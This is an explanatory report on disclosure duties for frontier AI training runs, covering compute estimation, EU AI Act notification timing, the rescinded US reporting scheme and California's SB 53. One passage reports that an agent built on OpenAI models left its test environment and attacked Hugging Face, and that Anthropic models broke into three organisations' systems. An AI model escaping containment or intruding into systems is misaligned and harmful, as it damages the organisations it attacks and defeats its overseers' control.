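# Disclosure duties for frontier AI training runs owed to regulators and other states

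## What is a training run, and what could be disclosed about one?

Disclosure duties for AI training runs are legal obligations to reveal facts about the computations that produce large AI models. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and only a few companies can pay for them. These companies, called frontier developers, train models near the limit of current capability, and outsiders have often learned of a run only when the company announced the finished model. Governments would like to know sooner, because officials may need time to prepare for a model with new abilities and want some assurance that nobody is conducting a dangerous run without their knowledge. Some laws now require developers to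 report such facts to a regulator. Many older treaties, written without AI in mind, require states to report similar facts to each other, for instance about chemicals or nuclear material.

### From reserved chips to a released model

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reconstructs the usual timetable for preparing a training run. It draws on limited public information and some informal conversations with company staff, so its figures are approximate. Three to twelve months before training, the developer plans its infrastructure and reserves or builds a cluster, a large group of connected chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). At this point it knows the most computing power it could use but only roughly how big the model will be. One to three months ahead, engineers choose the model's architecture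 and the amount of data. Two to six weeks ahead, they run scaling experiments, which test how performance changes with size. In about the last two weeks, the developer commits the hardware and fixes the configuration, and can then estimate the total computation with some confidence.

The next stage is pre-training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the large pre-training run as the foundational one, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. For a language model, the data is mostly text, split by software into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. According to Erben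 and colleagues, a leading run usually lasts two to four months. Meta used 16,384 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, needed more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas.

The developer then trains the model further. In fine-tuning, it uses a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. These steps used to take a small share of the computation, but that share has grown. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. By August 2026, OpenAI was describing its "largest planned frontier RL run" as a separate project. According to OpenAI's *Path to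 Astra* (2026), the company paused the run while it tested its safeguards and restarted it on 28 August. A reporting rule that applies only at the start of pre-training could therefore miss a very large computation later. Erben and colleagues also expect some developers to move towards continuous training, which has no obvious start or end. A deadline counted from the start of the run would then be hard to apply.

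Evaluation comes next in principle, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the steps often overlap and different developers sometimes carry them out. Testers measure what the model can do, and red-teamers try to provoke harmful behaviour from it. The company then uses the model internally, releases it, or both. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm through unauthorised actions during development, even with no outside customers. Yet Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, found that companies often shared information about capabilities only at deployment, when the period before release was already over.

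### Measuring a run in FLOP

Regulators who want one number for the size of a run mostly use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed, not the total operations in a run.

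For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in a training step. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four.

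Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters (N = 4 × 10¹¹) on 20 trillion tokens (D = 2 × 10¹³) would take 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ = 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP per token, or 2.4 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the whole run. That is nearly five times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities, and a little under half the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that American rules have used.

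The formula's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is close, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. But many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes any given token, and the formula can greatly overestimate their compute unless N includes only the active parameters. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, the same run would come to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below the European threshold. If a developer disclosed only its total parameter count and token count, a regulator could not tell whether the run exceeded the threshold.

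Reinforcement learning poses a different problem, because a model may use far more compute generating its training examples than learning from them. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, which used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP searching for each move and about 10¹¹ training on the result. Counting only the training would have missed almost all the compute. They would count the search but generally not the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text written by other models for use in training, because a developer can reuse that data elsewhere. The European Commission does count the compute used to generate such data, including any samples the developer discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. Two companies could therefore honestly report quite different totals for the same run. A compute figure means little without its counting rule, and the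 same applies to the alternative estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed, running time and average utilisation.

### What a developer could disclose before training

In 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They promised to assess risks "before and during training" as appropriate, and to tell the public how they did so unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They would share more sensitive details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. The commitments are voluntary and do not list what a company should share before a run begins. Haydn Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes eight items, with a benefit and a possible drawback for each.

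| Item | Benefit | Commercial or security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Evaluators, cyber agencies, schools and job centres can prepare | Rivals learn likely release dates and may change their own plans |
| Expected compute in FLOP | Shows whether the run will cross a legal threshold; helps predict capability and energy use | Hints at costs and performance |
| Description of the pre-training data | Points to particular dangers, for example if the data includes biological sequences | Exposes valuable datasets; may supply evidence for copyright lawsuits |
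| Expected capability and nearness to risk thresholds | Warns governments of new risks | Hints at performance and costs |
| Plans for monitoring during training | Reassures outsiders that the company would notice surprises | Could reveal cyber vulnerabilities |
| Location, owner, energy source and power of the cluster | Reassures governments that they know of every run; shows who is responsible | Hints at costs; may guide attackers |
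| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Shows whether the company protects the model from theft and sabotage, and where it needs help | Full details would help attackers |
| Evaluators, with their resources and time | Lets outsiders judge how serious the testing will be | Small: companies usually publish this later anyway |

Belfield thinks the paperwork would be light, because companies already have all of this information before they start a run. That is plausible in the final weeks before a run, but if companies had to report six months ahead, on the timetable Erben and colleagues give, they could offer only a rough guess at the compute and might not have settled on a dataset.

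The items on the list are more useful together than separately, because training time, compute, data and expected capability should be roughly consistent. Belfield suggests that officials question a developer whose figures are not. Suppose a company declared the 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the example run but only 2 trillion tokens of data. The formula would imply a model with 4 trillion active parameters, ten times as many as in the example, and an official could reasonably ask for an explanation. This check would not catch a company that invented a consistent set of figures.

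Expected capability is probably what governments most want disclosed, but it is also the least reliable item. A company decides the dates and location of a run, but it can only forecast capability, and Belfield himself accepts that surprises happen during training. More compute reliably makes a model better at predicting text, but Erben and colleagues report that it is a poor guide to performance on any individual task. Whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a bank depends on its performance on individual tasks. In early August 2026, OpenAI thought Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. It did not settle on that classification until 1 September, after further tests, even though the model already existed. An estimate made before training would have had much less evidence behind it.

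Belfield argues that keeping a training site's location secret is losing its value. He expects the biggest clusters to be too large to make economic sense for anything except frontier training, and satellite images can already show power plants and gas turbines. His argument seems right about the buildings but is less convincing about timing, since an attacker who knew when a particular run would occupy a particular site would know something that satellite images don't show. OpenAI publicly discussed the Texas site at Astra's launch, when the information could no longer help anyone disrupt that run.

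Belfield mostly leaves open which items should go to the public and which to governments alone. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose giving details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments, and sharing information about risks, accidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes mandatory reports on hardware stockpiles, which are not on Belfield's list. A stockpile shows what a company could train, so it may give better early warning if the company has not yet decided what to train.

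### Forms of duty, and who owes them to whom

The law can require developers to disclose any of these items in several ways. Under a publication duty, the developer must make the information available to everyone, including rivals and foreign governments. Under a notification duty, it must tell a named authority without being asked, usually by a deadline. Under an information request, it must answer the authority's questions. The EU's AI Act uses all three. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, notify the European Commission when a model will cross the compute threshold, and answer the Commission's questions. Requests are weak on their own because an authority cannot ask about a run it does not know exists.

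A company can inform a government without having a duty to do so, and can later stop. When OpenAI decided to slow down Astra's release, a White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). A duty to disclose is also different from a need for permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path from advance notice of a run, to a compulsory risk assessment, to approval by a regulator. At the first step, the government learns about the run but gains no power to stop it.

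In the duties described so far, developers owe information to a regulator or the public. States can also owe information to each other. Pistillo and Stix propose a similar arrangement, in which AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would share early signs of dangerous capabilities with each other, since progress in one region may create risks in another. This would depend on developers disclosing information to governments, because a government can pass on only what developers have told it, unless it trains models itself or relies on its spies.

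A state's duty to disclose its rules is different from a duty to disclose facts about a company's training runs. If a country publishes its AI statute, compute threshold and the form developers use to report their runs, another government can read exactly what a developer must file. It still does not know whether anyone has carried out the 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, where, or with what data. The first country could honour a treaty duty to publish its laws in full while keeping every training run on its territory secret.

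## What must a developer tell the European Union about a training run?

The European Union's AI Act requires a company that trains a large model for the European market to notify officials about that model, publish information about it, answer their questions, and keep technical records that they can ask to see. The notification's timing matters because it is the only way officials can learn of a run before it ends without having to ask.

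The Act calls such a company a "provider", and the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises it. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

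### Notice that a model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP

The notification duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities at more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. This figure is cumulative, so reinforcement learning after pre-training counts towards it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

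The AI Act's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information needed to show that the condition is or will be met. For the compute presumption, this means a FLOP figure and probably the calculation behind it. Article 52 does not require the developer to give the dates of the run, the location of the cluster, a description of the data or the capabilities it expects. Only one of the eight items that Belfield wants companies to share before a run is certain to be in the notice.

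A developer can attach arguments that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If officials reject them, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Those duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A rival company or a foreign government could learn from the list that a model has this status, but not necessarily how much compute the developer used.

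A developer also seems to owe this notice only once per model. Article 52 requires it when a model crosses the threshold, so a developer that has already given notice apparently doesn't have to do so again when it begins a large reinforcement-learning run on the same model, even if that run alone uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Officials would have to ask about the run or wait for a later report.

### When do the two weeks begin?

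Suppose a company carries out the example run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the company achieves 40% of that speed on average. The cluster then performs 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 6.91 × 10²³ FLOP per day. The run takes about 69 days and passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 14.5 days.

If the two weeks began only when the run crossed the threshold, the company could wait until day 28.5 to notify, by which time it would have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the two weeks began when the company's plan made crossing the threshold certain, the deadline would come much sooner. According to Erben and colleagues, developers commit the hardware and fix the configuration in about the last two weeks before training. A company that did so exactly two weeks ahead would have to notify by the day the run began.

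| Event that starts the two weeks | Day of the event | Last day for notice | Share of the run complete by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fixes its plan two weeks before the run | −14 | 0 | 0% |
| Company fixes its plan three days before the run | −3 | 11 | 16% |
| Run crosses 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 chips | 14.5 | 28.5 | 41% |
| Run crosses 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 chips | 2.9 | 16.9 | 100% (training ends on day 13.9) |

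If the notification deadline ran from the moment training crossed the compute threshold, a company with 100,000 chips could notify the Commission three days after training had finished. Such a company would probably choose a bigger run. Even so, as clusters grow, a deadline set this way gives the Commission less warning of a run of any given size.

The EU's legislators seem to have had the plan in mind. In Recital 112 of the AI Act's preamble, which gives the reasons for the rules, they point out that companies allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. They wanted the AI Office to learn of such models early, especially open-source ones, because enforcement is harder after an open release. On this reading, a company whose settled plan showed a total of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would break the law by waiting until day 28 to notify. But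 the recital refers to knowing before training ends, which is a weaker condition than knowing before it starts.

It is hard to decide when a company "knows" that it will cross the threshold. Suppose it reserves the 20,000 chips several months ahead, for 90 days. That gives it capacity for about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it may use part of this for experiments or divide the chips between smaller models, so at that point it knows only that it could cross the threshold. Or suppose it plans a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, and decides on day 12 to train for an extra week. That takes the total to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which nobody could have known at the start.

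In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben and colleagues propose that companies notify when they commit resources, before pre-training. They also call for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable certainty that a run will exceed the threshold. A trigger based on commitment seems better than one based on knowledge alone, because a commitment of hardware usually leaves contracts and schedules that let an official date it afterwards, while it is much harder to prove what a company knew and when. The proposal would still need a rule for runs that grow after they start.

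### Runs that the duty may not reach

The Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, meaning they make them available there for the first time, for example through an app, a download or a cloud service. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The exclusion appears in both the definition of a general-purpose model and the article on the Act's scope.

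A model halfway through training is in development, so a company could argue that it is not yet a general-purpose model and that no notice is due until release. That would leave the words "will be met" in Article 52 with almost no effect. A better reading is that the duty covers any run whose product the company intends to release in the EU. The Commission supports this reading in its FAQ, where it says that companies must notify it "when developing" a model with systemic risk and that the duty concerns models "to be placed on the EU market". However, the Commission accepts that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

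Intentions are a weak basis for early warning. A company could train a model in Texas, put off deciding whether to sell it in Europe until after testing, and truthfully say that it had no plan to sell there. If it never offered the model in the EU, it might never owe a notice. A state laboratory outside Europe that trained models only for its own government would also have no reason to notify.

A company may have to notify the Commission even about a model it uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) relies on recital 97, under which a company can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to anyone else's product or service and do not affect people's rights, but the exception does not cover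 models with systemic risk. A company that used the example model only to help its engineers in Paris would therefore probably have to notify the Commission, but probably not if it used the model only in California, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service is limited to use in the Union. I think this is the most serious gap, since a powerful model can cause harm inside a company before it reaches any customer.

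The rules also leave a gap for companies that retrain someone else's model. The Commission treats them as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On this reading, another company could use 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to retrain it, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk, and would not have to notify the Commission.

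### Records that officials can ask for

Developers must keep technical documentation for every general-purpose model, except some open-source models that don't carry systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The example run would pass that figure in about three and a half hours.

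According to the Commission's FAQ, the documentation covers the model's architecture, the training process, the computing resources and energy consumption, and the data used for training, testing and validation. Annex XI of the Act, which lists the required contents, also includes the training time. These are the most detailed facts about a run that the Act requires anyone to record, and officials could use them for the consistency checks that Belfield suggests. If the company in the example declared 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 69 days, an official could calculate an average speed of about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and ask which chips had achieved it.

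But the developer doesn't have to hand over these records until the AI Office asks for them, and national authorities have to ask through the AI Office. The developer must keep the records up to date throughout the model's life, which helps an investigator but doesn't alert anyone to a new run.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds detail and some deadlines. Its Model Documentation Form lists the required information, including compute, training time and energy use. A company that has signed the Code must have this information ready when it places the model on the market, but again it gives the AI Office the relevant parts on request.

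The Code's Safety and Security chapter goes further for models with systemic risk, because companies file documents under it without being asked. The European Commission lists two documents: a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risks, and a Model Report, which applies the Framework to a particular model. The Framework is due within weeks of the Article 52 notice, and the Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. The Model Report can therefore contain far more about capabilities than the notice does, but officials may not receive it until long after the training run has started. Companies that have not signed the Code must instead send the AI Office a report on how they intend to comply with the Act.

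The Code has modest legal force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act. Legislators reasoned that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company complies. Companies can still rely on a code that officials have assessed as adequate. A signatory that failed to file a Model Report would not automatically break the Act, but it would have to show in some other way that it had met its duties.

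### The public summary of training data

Developers must tell the public much less. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train their general-purpose models, including open-source ones. The Commission issued a standard template for this summary in July 2025, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

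The summary is mainly useful to copyright holders, who can look for signs that a company trained on their work. It could also help a safety researcher if it revealed, say, a large collection of biological data. But the duty concerns the training content, so it does not require the company to publish the compute, the number of chips or their location. The summary also gives no advance warning, because the company owes it for a model it places on the market and can wait until the data is final.

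### Questions, evaluations and fines

Information requests could fill some of these gaps. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can demand the documentation that the developer already keeps, or any further information it needs to assess the developer's compliance. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, but the developer must supply the information once it receives a request.

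EU officials can ask for the dates and location of a run if they can connect them with compliance. For example, they could reasonably ask when a company committed its cluster to the run, because the date would help show whether its Article 52 notice was late. They would find it harder to justify asking about a future run for a model that the company has no plans to release in Europe. The EU's courts can review how far such demands go.

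The AI Office can also test models itself. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists evaluating models and demanding corrective steps among the office's powers. According to Mondaq, the Commission can use Article 92 to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, and in serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU. Evaluations are a good way to check claims about capability but a poor way to check claims about the training run, because a finished model's answers do not reveal when or where it was trained and give at best a rough idea of the compute used.

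Under Article 101, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Mondaq lists ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer and obstructing an evaluation among the grounds for a fine.

The Commission has less power to investigate directly. Orrick (2024), a law firm, noted when the Act was nearly final that it did not let the Commission directly conduct interviews or take statements, as the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act do. The 2026 amendments partly changed this. Under the new Article 75a, AI Office officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but the power applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot a company has built on its own model. Frontier developers usually sell such products, so an inspection might turn up records of a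 training run. However, officials can enter only premises in the EU, so they could not inspect a cluster in Texas.

The amendments did not change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Commission can still change it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block within three months. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶ FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover the example run, though the Commission could still designate the model individually.

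### The first requests, August 2026

Until August 2026 the Commission relied heavily on developers' goodwill. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet produced an agreement on access to its Mythos model.

The Commission sent its first formal information requests within a month of gaining its enforcement powers, but published accounts disagree about the day. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he has an interest in the matter but is also well placed to know. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*,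 published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its powers "this week". Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right if Euractiv reported the requests three days earlier. 29 August was a Saturday, and Mondaq may have taken the date from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published that weekend.

The closest thing to an official account is a press briefing by the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, on 1 September. According to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to more than thirty companies but did not name them or their countries. The article also does not include the date the requests were sent, so 24 August is the best-supported date.

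Regnier said that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and security. On safety, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers would stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations and how they monitored a model after release. Only some developers of the most advanced models received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with the others. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

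The Commission sent the copyright questions to more than thirty companies, according to Euractiv and Mondaq. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

None of these accounts mentions a question about the compute, dates or location of a training run. The copyright questions do concern training data, and the physical security questions may cover where companies keep their models. But the Commission was mostly trying to find out whether companies could control the models they already had. This is understandable, because in July an agent built on two OpenAI models had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

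It is also slightly unclear what would happen to a company that did not reply. Mätzler reports that the Commission headed its letters "Simple request for information". Under the new Article 75a, a company does not have to answer a "simple request" about an AI system. Article 91, which applies to models, makes no such exception. Euractiv nevertheless reports that a company risks a fine for silence only after the Commission has sent a second request, whereas Mondaq says that ignoring a request is enough. Mondaq's account fits the text of Article 91 better, although the Commission may well send a reminder before it fines anyone.

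By mid-September the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relies on reporting by the German technology site Heise. A spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. Requests of this kind can lead to a formal investigation, but etailment does not report that the Commission had opened one. By December, according to Mätzler, the AI Office had a complaint tool, a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful of these for undisclosed training runs, because an employee can tell officials about a run they would not have known to ask about.

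### Can the Commission pass the facts to other governments?

*Article 78* of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests, among other things, when handling the information they obtain. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. These rules should make companies more willing to answer requests, but would also make it hard for the AI Office to collect every detail of every run in case it became useful later.

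Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where this is necessary and consistent with the relevant international and trade agreements. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate protection. The paragraph does not require them to ask for the company's consent.

Suppose the AI Office had received a notice about the example run, and a Canadian regulator had an arrangement of this kind. If the exchange was necessary, the Commission could tell the regulator that a company was using 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model. The Commission would not have to share the figure, and paragraph 5 gives Canada no right to demand it. The paragraph also covers only regulatory authorities, so it offers no obvious basis for giving the information to a foreign intelligence service. Paragraph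 4 preserves any existing rights and duties of the Commission and member states to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders, but it does not create a new duty to warn.

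## What must a developer tell governments outside the European Union?

Most frontier developers are American, and for a little over a year the United States was building a system that would have given officials up to six months' notice of large training runs. That effort ended in January 2025. Three American states have since written their own laws, and China, South Korea and the United Kingdom have each taken a different approach. None of these governments now requires a developer to give notice of a particular run.

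### The American federal scheme, 2023–2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The order required the Commerce Department to make companies report any ongoing or planned training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report who held the model's weights (its parameters), how the model had performed in red-team tests and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers.

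A second duty required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second at one data centre. The 20,000 chips in the example run reach only 2 × 10¹⁹, so their owner would not have had to report them. A company with slightly more than 100,000 of the same chips would have had to report them even if it had no training run planned.

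The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months. The same would have applied to large computing clusters. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about the training, the ownership of the weights, security and test results, and seven days to answer any request for clarification. For the next seven quarters it would have had to report changes or confirm that there were none. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

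This was a sensible design. The notice was short and served mainly to show officials when to start asking questions. Of the items on Belfield's list, it would have covered the rough dates of a run and the fact that its compute exceeded the threshold. Officials could have asked about most of the rest.

The quarterly schedule could still have produced late notices. Suppose the company in the example follows its 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.08 × 10²⁶. On the same cluster at the same speed, the two stages take about 69 and 87 days, or 156 in all. If the company settled on this plan the day after a quarterly deadline and began training two weeks later, its next notice would be due about 77 days into the run, about halfway through. If the bureau sent its questions that day, the answers would be due on day 107, about two-thirds of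 the way through. A company that had planned the run six months ahead would have given far more warning.

Each stage in the example is below 10²⁶ FLOP by itself. The proposed rule counted reinforcement learning as training, but its trigger was a "training run" above the threshold, so a company might have argued that it was conducting two smaller runs.

The Commerce Department never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described the order as "since-rescinded", and state legislators were drafting their own measures.

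### What Washington can require now

No US federal rule now requires a company to report a training run. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models, but under voluntary agreements with companies.

In another executive order, signed in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws stay in force unless a court, Congress or a valid federal regulation displaces them. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, written by the law firm Wiley, notes the tension between New York's separate standard and the administration's wish for one federal law. That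 federal law was still only a promise in late November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) mentions congressional majorities "who promise federal legislative action on AI".

The administration's main step on frontier safety has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An auditor with access to training records could learn a good deal about a run, but the press accounts mention no promise to share that information with the government.

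### California: publication at release

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, keeps the federal threshold by defining a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model and has used or intends to use that much compute. A "large frontier developer" is one that had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

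SB 53's definition of a frontier developer counts the compute a company intends to use, so a company that plans a run of 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts training. But the law does not require it to tell anyone that it has started.

Instead, the company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, meaning when it makes the model available for outsiders to use. The report gives the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with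 weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escapes control.

Large developers must also publish a framework for managing these risks, which must cover their capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The framework describes how a company intends to treat a dangerous model, but not whether it is training one. The only date that any of these publications gives for a particular model is its release date.

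Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority such as the police within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. These summaries are the filing most likely to reveal an unreleased model. For example, if a company used a new model to help write its own software, the summary might cover the risk that the model would evade oversight. It would not have to include the model's compute, data or training dates.

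SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Outsiders cannot currently check whether a model exceeded 10²⁶ operations without knowing roughly how much compute the developer used, and SB 53 does not require developers to disclose that to anyone.

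Before SB 53 became law, a report for California's governor by Bommasani and colleagues named data acquisition as one of the areas in which the public knew too little. SB 53 leaves it out, perhaps because of a separate Californian law, AB 2013. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), that law already required developers to post documentation of their training data when they made a system available to Californians.

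### When does the example run reach 10²⁶?

New York uses the same definitions as California, so both laws would start to cover the example run at the same point. After pre-training alone, at 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, neither law covers the model. If the company released it at that stage, it would not owe California or New York a transparency report, although it would already have had to notify the European Commission.

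The 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning changes this, because both states add later training to the original run. The total passes 10²⁶ FLOP on about day 145 of the 156. If the company planned both stages from the start, it would count as a frontier developer from day one. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only after testing the pre-trained model, it would probably become one when the second stage began, on about day 70.

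The company's counting method could also determine whether the total crosses the threshold. Suppose three-quarters of the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP went on generating attempts and the rest on learning from them. A company that counted only the remaining quarter would get a total of 6.3 × 10²⁵, well under the threshold. The statutes include "computing for" reinforcement learning, which seems broad enough to cover the attempts, since the training cannot happen without them. But neither statute has a detailed counting rule like the European Commission's, and officials cannot correct the calculation if they do not see it.

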